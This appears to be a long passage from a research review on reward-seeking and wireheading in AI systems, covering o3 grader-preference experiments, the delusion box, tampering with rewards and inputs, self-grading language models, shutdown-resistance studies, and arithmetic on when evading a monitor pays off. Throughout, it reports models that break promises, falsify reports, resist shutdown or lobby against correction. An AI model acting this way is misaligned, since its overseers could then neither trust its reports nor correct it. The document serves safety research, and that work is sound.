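### Why good behaviour cannot settle the question

The usual remedy for goal misgeneralization is more varied training. If designers place the coin somewhere different in each level, an agent that only runs right will miss it and lose reward, and training will weaken the habit.

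This remedy does not work against reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a faithful system and a grader-pleaser do the same things and receive the same reward. To tell them apart, developers need a case in which the grader rewards something else. But the grader-pleaser earns more in such a case, so training on it would strengthen the tendency they want to remove. If developers correct the grader, the grader-pleaser will follow the corrected version, and the two systems will again be indistinguishable.

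Developers can look for reward-seeking in a model's reasoning, which many current models write out before they answer and which sometimes mentions the grader openly. A companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example from a late-training version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

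Written reasoning is still an unreliable measure. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the written reasoning of two o3 versions mentioned graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, but their final actions targeted the grader in 39 to 42 percent. Grader awareness can also be missing from the written text entirely. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads internal activity found signs of grader awareness in around 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Such awareness alone does not show that the grader influences a model's actions, since the model might still do what the user asked.

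Describing a fictional grader in the prompt is also an unreliable way to test whether a model seeks reward, because capable models may recognize the test. In one transcript, a model sided with the user, which looked faithful, but its stated reason was that graders would reward it for doing so.

### Instilling opposite beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed before testing them. "Belief" here means information that a model has absorbed and can act on. They used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on invented documents that treat some claim as true. The researchers wrote descriptions of fictional worlds, and a language model expanded each into about 4,600 documents, including blog posts, internal memos and academic papers. The documents described what various parties rewarded or preferred, but never showed an AI system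 acting on those preferences, because the model being tested could then have simply copied that behavior.

An early version of the experiment gave misleading results. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European Union law favoured list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law and began to use list comprehensions. A faithful model might likewise adopt a grader's preference because it assumes that users share it.

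To remove this ambiguity, the final version put the grader in direct conflict with another party. The researchers trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred list comprehensions and users preferred explicit loops, and in the other's the preferences were reversed. The measure was the difference between the copies:

gap = R(grader wants A, rival wants B) − R(grader wants B, rival wants A)

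Here R is how often the model does A. If the first copy used comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties, or gave them equal weight, would have a gap of about zero. For most comparisons the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, because a rate near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move in percentage points.

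The rivals were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law that served as a control. Besides list comprehensions, the study used the choice between single and double quotation marks and the way a program handles errors. None of these coding-style questions has a correct answer, so a model had no independent reason to prefer one side.

The researchers first tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On list comprehensions, the grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 points. On three other sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version, partly because the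 original model already favoured the grader. That explanation is plausible, but the validation was still only partly successful.

### What the o3 checkpoints did

The main experiment used four checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from an o3 reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities. None had received safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding features, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference. They then examined the copies' coding style in 14 sets of tasks.

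Averaged over these tasks, the model's preference for the grader over each rival grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between rivals changed comparatively little or not at all, so training did more than make the model more responsive to any authority it read about. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less certain on ethical dilemmas and longer programming exercises.

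Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In this experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a coding task that it could complete only with that tool. Some copies had absorbed documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. For the others, the researchers swapped the two preferences. This table shows how often the model broke its promise:

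| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the grader rewarded completion, the odds of a broken promise were about 68 times as high in the late checkpoint and about twice as high in the early one. The late checkpoint also followed the grader in the other direction, usually keeping its promise when it believed that the grader wanted honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

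The model broke promises even early in training. Before the documents were introduced, the early checkpoint broke its promise much more often than in either condition of the experiment, and the late checkpoint did so close to 87 percent of the time. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general. The model's dependence on the grader, however, grew during training. The late checkpoint kept breaking promises at nearly its usual rate when it believed the grader favored completion, and almost stopped when it believed the grader favored honesty.

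A second honesty test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, produced a similar pattern. The late checkpoint's willingness to falsify the reports depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the early checkpoint's did.

The 9 percent figure is encouraging, but a developer that saw only that condition might conclude that the model was fairly honest, even though the same model broke most of its promises when it had different beliefs about the grader. If a model keeps its word because it expects a reward, passing an honesty test is weak evidence of how it will behave when it thinks nobody is grading.

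### How far the findings reach

The study is good evidence that reward-seeking grew in this run, but it covers only one run of one model family. It is not direct evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released, because the checkpoints had no safety training. Most of the tasks were also short and simple, whereas the greatest concern is about systems that work independently for long periods.

The late checkpoint might have learned the documents better, or recalled them more often because it reasoned at greater length. Højmark and colleagues examined these and other explanations and found that none adequately explained the increase in grader preference. The flat results for pairs without the grader support their conclusion, since better learning should have affected those pairs too. Differences in how convincing the documents were could still bias the overall level of grader preference, but they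 are less likely to explain the increase because all the checkpoints received the same documents.

Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways, and the researchers did not compare the original and altered models broadly on unrelated tasks. However, Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained models to cheat on coding tests, and these showed larger grader gaps than the originals, as expected if the method works.

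Other evidence is mixed. Schoen, a co-author of the July study, reports that, in a toy environment, a model increasingly favoured hints about reward over direct instructions as capabilities training went on. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not reproduce the July result in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks.

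A negative result is hard to interpret here. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably, and they warn that finding no effect in a new model could reflect a poor setup. The warning is fair, but it makes the method less useful as a safety test, because a developer who found no reward-seeking would not know whether to be reassured. Olmo's training may also have been too different from o3's to produce the same tendency.

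The results also do not refute Turner's claim that training need not produce a system that aims at reward, and the coin agent remains an example of this. The measure detects behaviour that depends on beliefs about the grader, but it does not show whether the model values approval for its own sake, uses it to protect another goal, or has only learned a general habit of checking what graders want. The o3 checkpoints show that training can still strengthen such behaviour, including when it conflicts with what the model believes its developers want.

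### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

If some training runs encourage reward-seeking and others do not, the variety of tasks may be part of the reason. *Physics of RL* explores this idea with a simple mathematical model in which a system approaches each task either by reasoning about reward or by using skills specific to that task. If p is the probability that it reasons about reward, its expected score is p × r + (1 − p) × s, where r is its average score with such reasoning and s is its average score without it. Training increases p while r is greater than s. But the task-specific skills also improve with practice, so s may catch up with r before reward-seeking has spread.

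Suppose a system starts by reasoning about reward in one attempt in 1,000, and each round of training on one kind of task raises the odds of such reasoning by 10 percent. After 40 rounds, task-specific skills have caught up and the advantage disappears. With only one kind of task, reward-seeking will have reached about 4 percent of attempts by then. Now suppose there are ten kinds of task, and reasoning about reward carries over fully between them, while the task-specific skills do not carry over at all. The odds then rise about 2.6-fold in every round, and reward-seeking accounts for more than half of all attempts by the eighth round.

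In *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can likewise come to dominate even if it is rare at the start, but the rarer it is, the more varied the training has to be.

These conclusions hold only if reasoning about reward earns more reward than the alternatives at the start and transfers between tasks at least as well. Skills unrelated to pleasing a grader, such as careful reading and arithmetic, also transfer well. If they improve quickly enough, reward-seeking may never gain an advantage. A penalty for long reasoning could also discourage reward-seeking, since thinking about the grader makes the reasoning longer.

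Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general, formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research aim to replace qualitative arguments about which traits training favours with quantities that researchers can compare and test. They checked the framework empirically on several training pipelines. Such measurements could help test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

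If that hypothesis is right, the remedy for the coin agent has a drawback. Varying the tasks exposes narrow habits such as running right, because they stop earning reward, but it also favours any strategy that works wherever there is a grader. The o3 study cannot test the hypothesis because it followed one run and did not compare narrower and broader mixes of tasks. A direct test would train copies of the same model with equal computing power on narrower and broader sets of tasks and compare how much each copy's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

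## When the process that produces the reward becomes something to change

A system that aims at reward can get more of it by doing its task better or by changing the process that produces the reward. Whether training creates such systems is an empirical question, but researchers can separately study what these systems would choose.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a device called the delusion box that sits between an agent and the world. The agent sends the box a program, and the box runs it on everything the world sends back, including the reward. At first the program passes everything on unchanged.

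Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per step, while an agent in the box can set its reward to the maximum of 1.0. Entering reduces its total reward by 5, perhaps because the agent has to build the box first. With 100 steps left, honest work would earn 80 and the box 95. With 20 steps left, honest work would earn 16 and the box 15. The box adds 0.2 per step, so a reward maximizer has more reason to enter the further ahead it plans, and it enters whenever more than 25 steps remain. If there is no fixed end and the agent discounts each later step by a constant factor, it enters when that factor is above 0.96.

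Now suppose the agent predicts what will happen in the world and scores it with its current reward function, which counts completed work. No work gets done in the box, so with 100 steps left the agent compares 80 for honest work with −5 for entering. The false reading adds nothing to the score because the agent is scoring work rather than readings.

Ring and Orseau's own agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power. They have to learn whether a box exists, and using it carries no penalty in this model. If honest work yields an average reward of r, the reward maximizer starts using the box no later than when its confidence that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r). For r = 0.8, that is about 83 percent.

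The paper also considers agents that do not maximize reward. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations would feed itself the shortest series of observations that meets the goal. An agent that tries to predict its observations would feed itself something easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid relying on the box, because it could learn nothing about the outside world from the output of its own program. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than theorems.

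They then let the environment alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, any alteration turns the agent into one that sets its own reward to zero. A reward maximizer with a delusion box then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, since only a change to its code can still lower its reward.

### Two kinds of tampering

Everitt and colleagues analyse these incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximizes and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow shows what the agent knows when it makes a decision. An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to the reward.

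For an ordinary reward maximizer, there are three such chains:

- action → state of the world → reward
- action → reward function → reward
- action → sensors → observation → reward

Designers want the agent to earn reward by changing the state of the world, but it can also tamper with the reward function or its inputs. Reward function tampering includes changing the program that computes the reward or the feedback that trains it. For example, some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set the score. Input tampering leaves the reward program intact but gives it misleading information through the sensors. A self-driving car might exploit a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived.

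A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot establish one, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible. For example, if a reward function already gives every state the maximum reward, the agent gains nothing by changing it, even though the diagram contains the chain of arrows.

In the diagrams, if every chain from an item to the reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent can benefit from influencing that item only by making it more informative. Several of the proposed designs rely on this rule.

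### Designs that protect the reward function

Everitt and colleagues compare designs in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward program mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the program. At two other squares, the agent itself can switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

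| Design | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Maximizes whatever reward it receives | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Scores the future by its present reward function and foresees later changes to it | Leaves the switches alone but avoids the user |
| Scores the future by its present reward function and ignores later changes to it | Leaves the switches alone and does not avoid the user |
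| Treats the user's correction as evidence of the intended reward | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Predicts the correction the user would have made if the agent had behaved safely | Collects diamonds |

An agent that scores future outcomes with its present reward function has no motive to switch both rewards to +1, because a more generous function later would not raise that score. But its later actions will follow whatever function is in place at the time. An agent that foresees this has a reason to preserve its present function, so it avoids the user, who would correct it, and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its present function will govern all its later actions has no reason to seek or avoid the correction.

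Both versions assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward for a state depends on that state alone. If other people could read the function, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. The version that foresees changes also assumes that the reward function reveals nothing about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might provoke a correction to learn from the user's reaction.

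An agent that ignores later changes does not prepare for a new aim. It might push the diamonds into a corner from which it cannot retrieve them, and so be unable to act on a later correction.

An agent that treats corrections as evidence pursues an intended reward that it can't alter. The rule about information implies that it can gain only by making the user's feedback more informative. That is usually welcome, but it could include forcefully interrogating the user. The designer must also specify how the feedback relates to what the user wants. The agent can't learn this relationship from data, because it never observes the intended reward. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction.

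The last design in the table avoids this difficulty by having the agent predict the reward function that would have resulted from a fixed, safe way of acting. The prediction is reliable only if the same process produces the user's corrections in the real and imagined cases. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case.

### Designs that protect the input

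In another version of the grid, the agent sees only the squares near it and can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera. Protecting the reward function does not help here, because the function is working correctly on false information.

One remedy is to base the reward on the whole record of actions and observations, which would show that the agent had stopped to collect the pictures. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed rule for choosing actions reliably completes the task. This result has limited practical use because the function in their argument rewards only that rule, and a designer who already knew the rule could simply program it.

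Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) takes a more practical approach, defining the goal in terms of the agent's model of the world rather than its raw observations. If the model includes the fact that a picture is covering the agent's camera, it can still represent the goal area as empty, so the agent gains nothing from the picture.

This design assumes that the agent's model tracks the task accurately and that the reward function can interpret the model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts the need for accuracy but argues that an agent with a bad model faces simpler dangers. An agent that mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, for example, might shoot itself while drying its hair. This is a reasonable answer on accuracy, but it doesn't solve the problem of interpretation. The designers still have to find what represents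 a diamond in the goal area within a learned model, and an agent can exploit any mistake they make.

### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines an agent that can replace its own utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes. The paper's example is a chess program that sends its moves as text. Because of a bug, it can also send a command that makes its utility function always return 1, the maximum.

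Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose it discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9, which makes the highest possible total 10. If it keeps its goal, it expects to average 0.8 per step, for a total of 8. If it rewrites the goal, it will stop caring about chess and average only 0.1 by the original standard. The paper distinguishes three kinds of agent, which would value the options like this:

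| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic: scores the future by its future utility function | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant: uses its current function but assumes its behaviour will not change | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic: uses its current function and predicts how its behaviour will change | 8 | 1 |

The paper proves the general versions of these results. Rewriting the goal is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. An ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting its goal, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts out acting optimally will make only modifications that leave its behaviour just as good by its original standard. Hibbard had already proved that at least one optimal plan leaves the goal unchanged, and the 2016 theorem extends this to every optimal plan. The theorem holds even if the agent can make any modification at any time,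 but it assumes the agent knows what each modification will do.

The theorem does not cover the information that reaches the utility function. The realistic chess agent would not change its goal, but it might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. Ring and Orseau make the same point about the Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. That safeguard would not stop the machine from using the delusion box.

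Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to change its goal, even if they had got the goal wrong. If the goal was supposed to change as the agent learned more about what people value, the agent would have a reason to turn itself into one that no longer learned.

Not everyone accepts that intelligent machines will protect their goals. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* surveys proposed solutions to wireheading and concludes that the problem remains unsolved for rational self-improving systems above a certain level of capability. This conclusion is compatible with the 2016 theorem, which describes an agent that already evaluates the future correctly, without showing how to build one.

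### The signal and what it stands for

The designs so far assume that the agent has the right goal, or that its designers can specify how to learn it. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent that learns its goal from observations can never separate the message from what it refers to. If people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them.

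Cohen explains the idea with a thought experiment in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the number.

Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The world hypothesis is that reward depends on how good the world is, and the signal hypothesis is that it depends on the number that reaches the agent's computer. The agent could test them by holding a card marked "1" in front of the camera. If its reward rises while the world stays the same, the world hypothesis is wrong. No observation can count against the signal hypothesis in this way, because every reward the agent observes comes through the computer.

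Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* restates the six premises:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a human.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the signal hypothesis.
4. An experiment that separates the hypotheses is possible and costs little according to both.
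5. If there is no conceivable theoretical argument that a feat is impossible, an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably achieve it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible.

The first premise means that the agent will think of the signal hypothesis, and the next three mean that it will test it. Suppose honest work again earns 0.8 per step and control of the signal would earn 1.0. The agent gives the signal hypothesis a probability of 1 percent, and the card test takes one step. Testing loses the agent 0.8 if the world hypothesis is true and gains it 0.2 in every step from then on if the signal hypothesis is true. The test is worthwhile if more than about 400 steps remain. If the probability were one in a million, more than about 4 million steps would have to remain.

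An agent whose test succeeded would want to secure the signal permanently. The fifth premise implies that it can probably find a way to do this, and the sixth that it can probably overcome the people who try to stop it. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarizes the conclusion as a contest over natural resources, in which the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food.

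### Objections and replies

Turner raises the most basic objection, that an agent can earn reward without aiming at it. Cohen accepts that this could be true of a program trained on chess, but describes an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use the rewards from its first attempts to work out what produces reward. Cohen argues that the agent would find this strategy useful elsewhere too.

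The reply is convincing for agents that receive rewards as they work and must learn from them quickly. It applies less clearly to systems that developers train and then deploy without further reward. Cohen concedes that an agent has nothing to gain from the experiment once it has stopped learning, but expects few developers to give up continual learning without a good reason.

An agent might also be strongly biased towards the world hypothesis. Cohen thinks this is likely for a program that has only seen chessboards, because "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler theory than one involving a computer and its memory. But agents that do economically useful work will mostly have to model the physical world anyway, and once they do, the signal hypothesis needs little extra detail. Still, in estimates that deliberately lean towards optimism, Cohen gives a 25 percent chance that at least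 35 percent of extremely advanced agents will have this strong bias.

Designers could also make the experiment unattractive to the agent. The card test would never be worthwhile for an agent that cared only about the next 100 steps. Cohen considers this short-sightedness a straightforward way to undermine the fourth premise, but doubts that everyone will accept it, since many organizations will want agents that plan for the long term. A sufficiently pessimistic agent might also avoid the test because the result could be bad. The argument might not apply to quantilizers either, which choose at random among the better plans, though Cohen worries that they would not be capable enough.

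The fifth premise is the weakest, because failing to prove something impossible is poor evidence that it is possible. Cohen argues that an advanced agent has a vast range of possible plans, so anyone who says that none of them would work has to show why. That is a good reason not to rely on a safeguard merely because nobody has broken it yet, but it does not show that an agent could break every safeguard. Cohen describes an exception, in which the agent and a human operator stay sealed in a room during a task, and any breach ends the task. This set-up might allow a proof that the agent could not interfere with its reward, but Cohen expects few developers to adopt it voluntarily.

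Cohen also disagrees with Everitt and colleagues about which kind of tampering matters, and considers input tampering the serious problem. Cohen argues that an agent that plans with a model of the world does not need to model a reward function it already knows, so it would not see the function as something it could change. Cohen also argues that the solution based on the agent's beliefs works only in a known environment, so designers would have to write a perfect model of the world by hand.

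Everitt and colleagues expect a model trained to predict future observations to represent the real diamonds, as long as the observations sometimes reveal them, so designers do not have to write the model by hand. This answers part of the criticism, but their reward function still has to interpret the learned model correctly. The disagreement is therefore about whether designers can specify a goal in terms of a model they did not write.

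### Language models that grade themselves

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tests a simple form of control over reward. The researchers trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

The training had three versions. In the control version, an external score determined the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward. The two self-grading versions differed only in whether the grade counted, so comparing them isolates the effect of controlling the reward.

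The paper proves that if an action that manipulates the reward always produces the maximum of 1, and honest work produces at most r, then manipulation earns at least 1 − r more. For a model that grades itself, the manipulating action is to give itself full marks.

The results matched this prediction. When Llama's own grades determined its reward on the summarization task, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. With external scoring, accuracy was about 0.20. The model's grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 on average when they determined its reward, and by about 0.55 when they did not. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and control over the reward accounted for the other 0.37 or so. The accuracy measure was crude, since it scored summaries by how closely their wording matched a reference summary.

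Inflation was much lower, at about 0.20, on film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got about 75 percent of the answers right, so a model can manipulate its reward and still do the task.

The experiment shows that training will lead a model to exploit a reward channel it controls. It does not show that either model understood the channel or planned to manipulate it, because ordinary reinforcement would make high grades more common anyway. Both models were far smaller than the leading systems. Separating the grade from the reward removed the direct incentive to inflate grades, but the paper warns that a more capable model might still do so to influence whether people deploy it.

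### Screening experience before learning from it

The idea of judging the future by present values remained largely theoretical until Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built it into standard learning programs in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. Their method treats each new experience (a record of one step's situation, action, reward and what happened next) as a possible change to the agent's values.

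When a reward differs noticeably from what the agent predicted, the program makes two temporary copies of the agent. It trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it. It then scores the behaviour of both copies using the original agent's current estimates of reward and long-term value. If the copy trained with the experience scores lower, the program discards the experience.

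In one test, an agent had to move a box upwards, but a square at the bottom gave it 5 extra points each time it moved the box down. An agent that learned from these points would start moving the box the wrong way. The program's current estimates still rate moving the box up as better, so it rejects the experience before those estimates can change.

The researchers tested the method in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. The ordinary learning programs exploited the faulty rewards. With the screening method, agents performed about as well on the intended task as agents trained directly on the true reward. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robot tasks.

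Looking ahead was necessary. A version that compared the agent before and after a single training step did not reliably prevent hacking, because the agent's estimates already favoured the hack by the time its behaviour changed.

The method depends on starting with experience that contains no hacking. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected this experience in versions without the loophole, and for the robots they used random movements, which rarely triggered the fault. In the box task, 300 steps of such training were enough for every run to succeed, but without any, the method did no better than ordinary learning. Clean data also explains much of the benefit. An agent that kept its initial reward model, without any screening, matched the agents trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but failed badly where that model contained errors.

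Input tampering remained difficult to prevent. In one grid world, the agent had to water tomatoes, but stepping on a bucket made every tomato look watered. The method worked there only after the researchers supplied a model of the world that the bucket did not affect. Most of the other tests also predicted what each copy would do using the true rules of the environment, which a designer would not have in a complex setting.

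Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the agent's estimates are always within some margin of the true value, accepting an experience can make the resulting behaviour worse by at most twice that margin, compared with training without it. The limit applies to each experience separately, so small losses could still add up. The proof also doesn't show how to obtain accurate estimates. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent could learn from the start that hitting targets was valuable, and the screening would then accept experiences that led it to circle in the lagoon. It might also reject experiences that would have taught it to finish the race.

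## Why monitoring and correction come under the same pressure

An agent that cannot alter its reward or its sensors may still gain by making the people and programs that check its work less effective. If getting caught or retrained lowers its expected score, preventing either outcome raises that score.

Suppose honest work earns a system 6 points. A shortcut earns 10 if nobody detects it and costs 10 if somebody does. With a detection rate of p, the shortcut is worth 10(1 − p) − 10p on average, or 10 − 20p, which exceeds 6 only when p is below 20 percent. More generally, if honest work pays h, an undetected shortcut pays u and a detected one costs d, the shortcut is the better choice when

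p < (u − h) / (u + d)

At a detection rate of 30 percent, the shortcut has an expected reward of 4, so a system that maximizes expected reward works honestly for 6. If the rate fell to 10 percent, the shortcut's expected reward would rise by 4, to 8, but the system would gain only 2 because it could already get 6 by working honestly. It would therefore sacrifice up to 2 points of reward to lower the rate to 10 percent.

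A small reduction in the detection rate would not benefit this system, because honest work would still have the higher expected reward at, say, 22 percent. Developers who keep detection well above the threshold therefore remove the motive for minor interference as well as the motive to cheat. Heavier penalties also help, since raising the penalty for a detected shortcut from 10 to 30 would lower the threshold from 20 to 10 percent.

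If the monitor sometimes flags honest work by mistake, heavier penalties increase what an honest system would gain from the monitor's removal. Suppose it flags 10 percent of honest work, with the same penalty of 10. Honest work is then worth 4.4 on average, and a system that never takes the shortcut would gain 1.6 if the monitor were removed. With a penalty of 30, it would gain 3.6.

The threshold also rises when honest work earns fewer points. If honest work earned only 2 points, the shortcut would have the higher expected score at any detection rate below 40 percent. *OPAL* (2026), a study of coding agents that rewrite computer-checked proofs to improve a numerical measure, fits this pattern. Its audit for gamed proofs raised only three alarms, but all were on the hardest project. In the same study, fabrications made up 13 of 27 accepted results when the agents had no rules, and 2 of 27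 when the rules were only advice.

Developers can raise the effective detection rate by making tests indistinguishable from real tasks. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses an agent that does not know whether it is facing a test or a real task. To pass a test, a misaligned agent has to act as its developers wish, but doing so lowers its payoff if the task is real. In the example above, the shortcut no longer raises the agent's average payoff once at least a fifth of tasks are tests that would catch it. The agent then has a reason to find out which tasks are tests. If 30 percent of tasks were tests, always knowing which ones would raise its average payoff from 6 to 8.8.

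### When correction itself is the cost

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) simulated an agent that runs a car factory. Each petrol car earns the agent 2 points until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses it 2 points after that. An electric car always earns 1 point. At each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later button press. If it does not lobby, people press the button after six steps.

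The agent earns 20 points for an extra step of making petrol cars, compared with 10 for electric cars, and a round of lobbying means making only one fewer petrol car. The agent lobbied for delay whenever it had any power to do so, and with enough influence it postponed the button press for the factory's entire life. But it switched to electric cars as instructed whenever people pressed the button, so it would have passed a test of whether it obeyed the button.

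An agent with a more benevolent goal may still have this incentive. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that the possibility of human override is a disadvantage to any agent that regards its goal as settled. An agent whose goal is human welfare has a reason not to harm people, but it may still gain by making them less likely to override it.

Clark also describes the argument's limits. The agent has an incentive to interfere only if some way of doing so would gain it more than it would lose, and only if it sees no value in being corrected. Suppose an agent expects 100 points from a project, and there is a 10 percent chance that people will stop it and leave it with nothing. Removing that chance is worth 10 points. If half of those interventions would instead save the agent from losing 100 points, its expected loss from being stopped is zero, and it has no incentive to prevent it.

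### What deliberate interference requires

The argument applies only to a system that can predict that a check will lower its score and that it could act to prevent this. The coin-seeking agent that ran past its coin could not make such predictions.

As with the delusion box, the system also needs a long enough horizon, because interference usually sets it back now and benefits it later. In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) uses philosophy to reach a similar condition, that when designers give a system an end to pursue over an extended period, the things that make the end achievable become necessary to it.

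The system also needs some means of influence. With its lobbying power set to zero, Holtman's agent built petrol cars for six steps and then switched. The system must also be pursuing the score, or something that depends on it. A system that aimed only to do the task as its developers intended would lose little from an accurate check.

An AI agent can resist correction without having a survival instinct. *SurvAIval* (2026), which measures self-preservation in AI agents, defines it as behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses an agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The paper attributes the incentive for this behaviour to the agent's objective, since an agent that developers have shut down or retrained no longer pursues that objective.

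In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that writers on existential risk draw too much from such arguments. A system may have many goals, and staying switched on could serve one but conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. Predicting whether it will resist shutdown therefore requires knowing its goals and how it weighs them. Thorstad adds that a system would need unusual goals to resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe, because the catastrophe would also frustrate many goals.

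The experimental evidence is also mixed. Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2 percent in o3, zero in GPT-5 and 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2 percent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the remaining resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply.

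These results suggest that much of the resistance came from an unfinished task and unclear instructions. They are evidence against a persistent drive to survive in most of these models, though they come from 2025 systems and one simple task. The payoff argument is narrower than the claim Thorstad criticizes, because it applies only to systems that meet its conditions and does not extend to catastrophe.

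### Selection that no system intends

Training can weaken a monitor even when the model has no foresight and no knowledge that the monitor exists. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at a task, of which 9,000 are honest, 900 use a conspicuous shortcut and 100 use an inconspicuous one. The monitor catches 90 percent of the conspicuous shortcuts and 5 percent of the inconspicuous ones. Developers discard whatever it catches and train the model on the rest, so the next batch has the same mix as the attempts that got through. For simplicity, this table holds the number of honest attempts at 9,000:

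| Round | Conspicuous shortcuts | Inconspicuous shortcuts | Shortcuts caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 815 | 82% |
| 2 | 90 | 95 | 86 | 46% |
| 3 | 9 | 90 | 13 | 13% |

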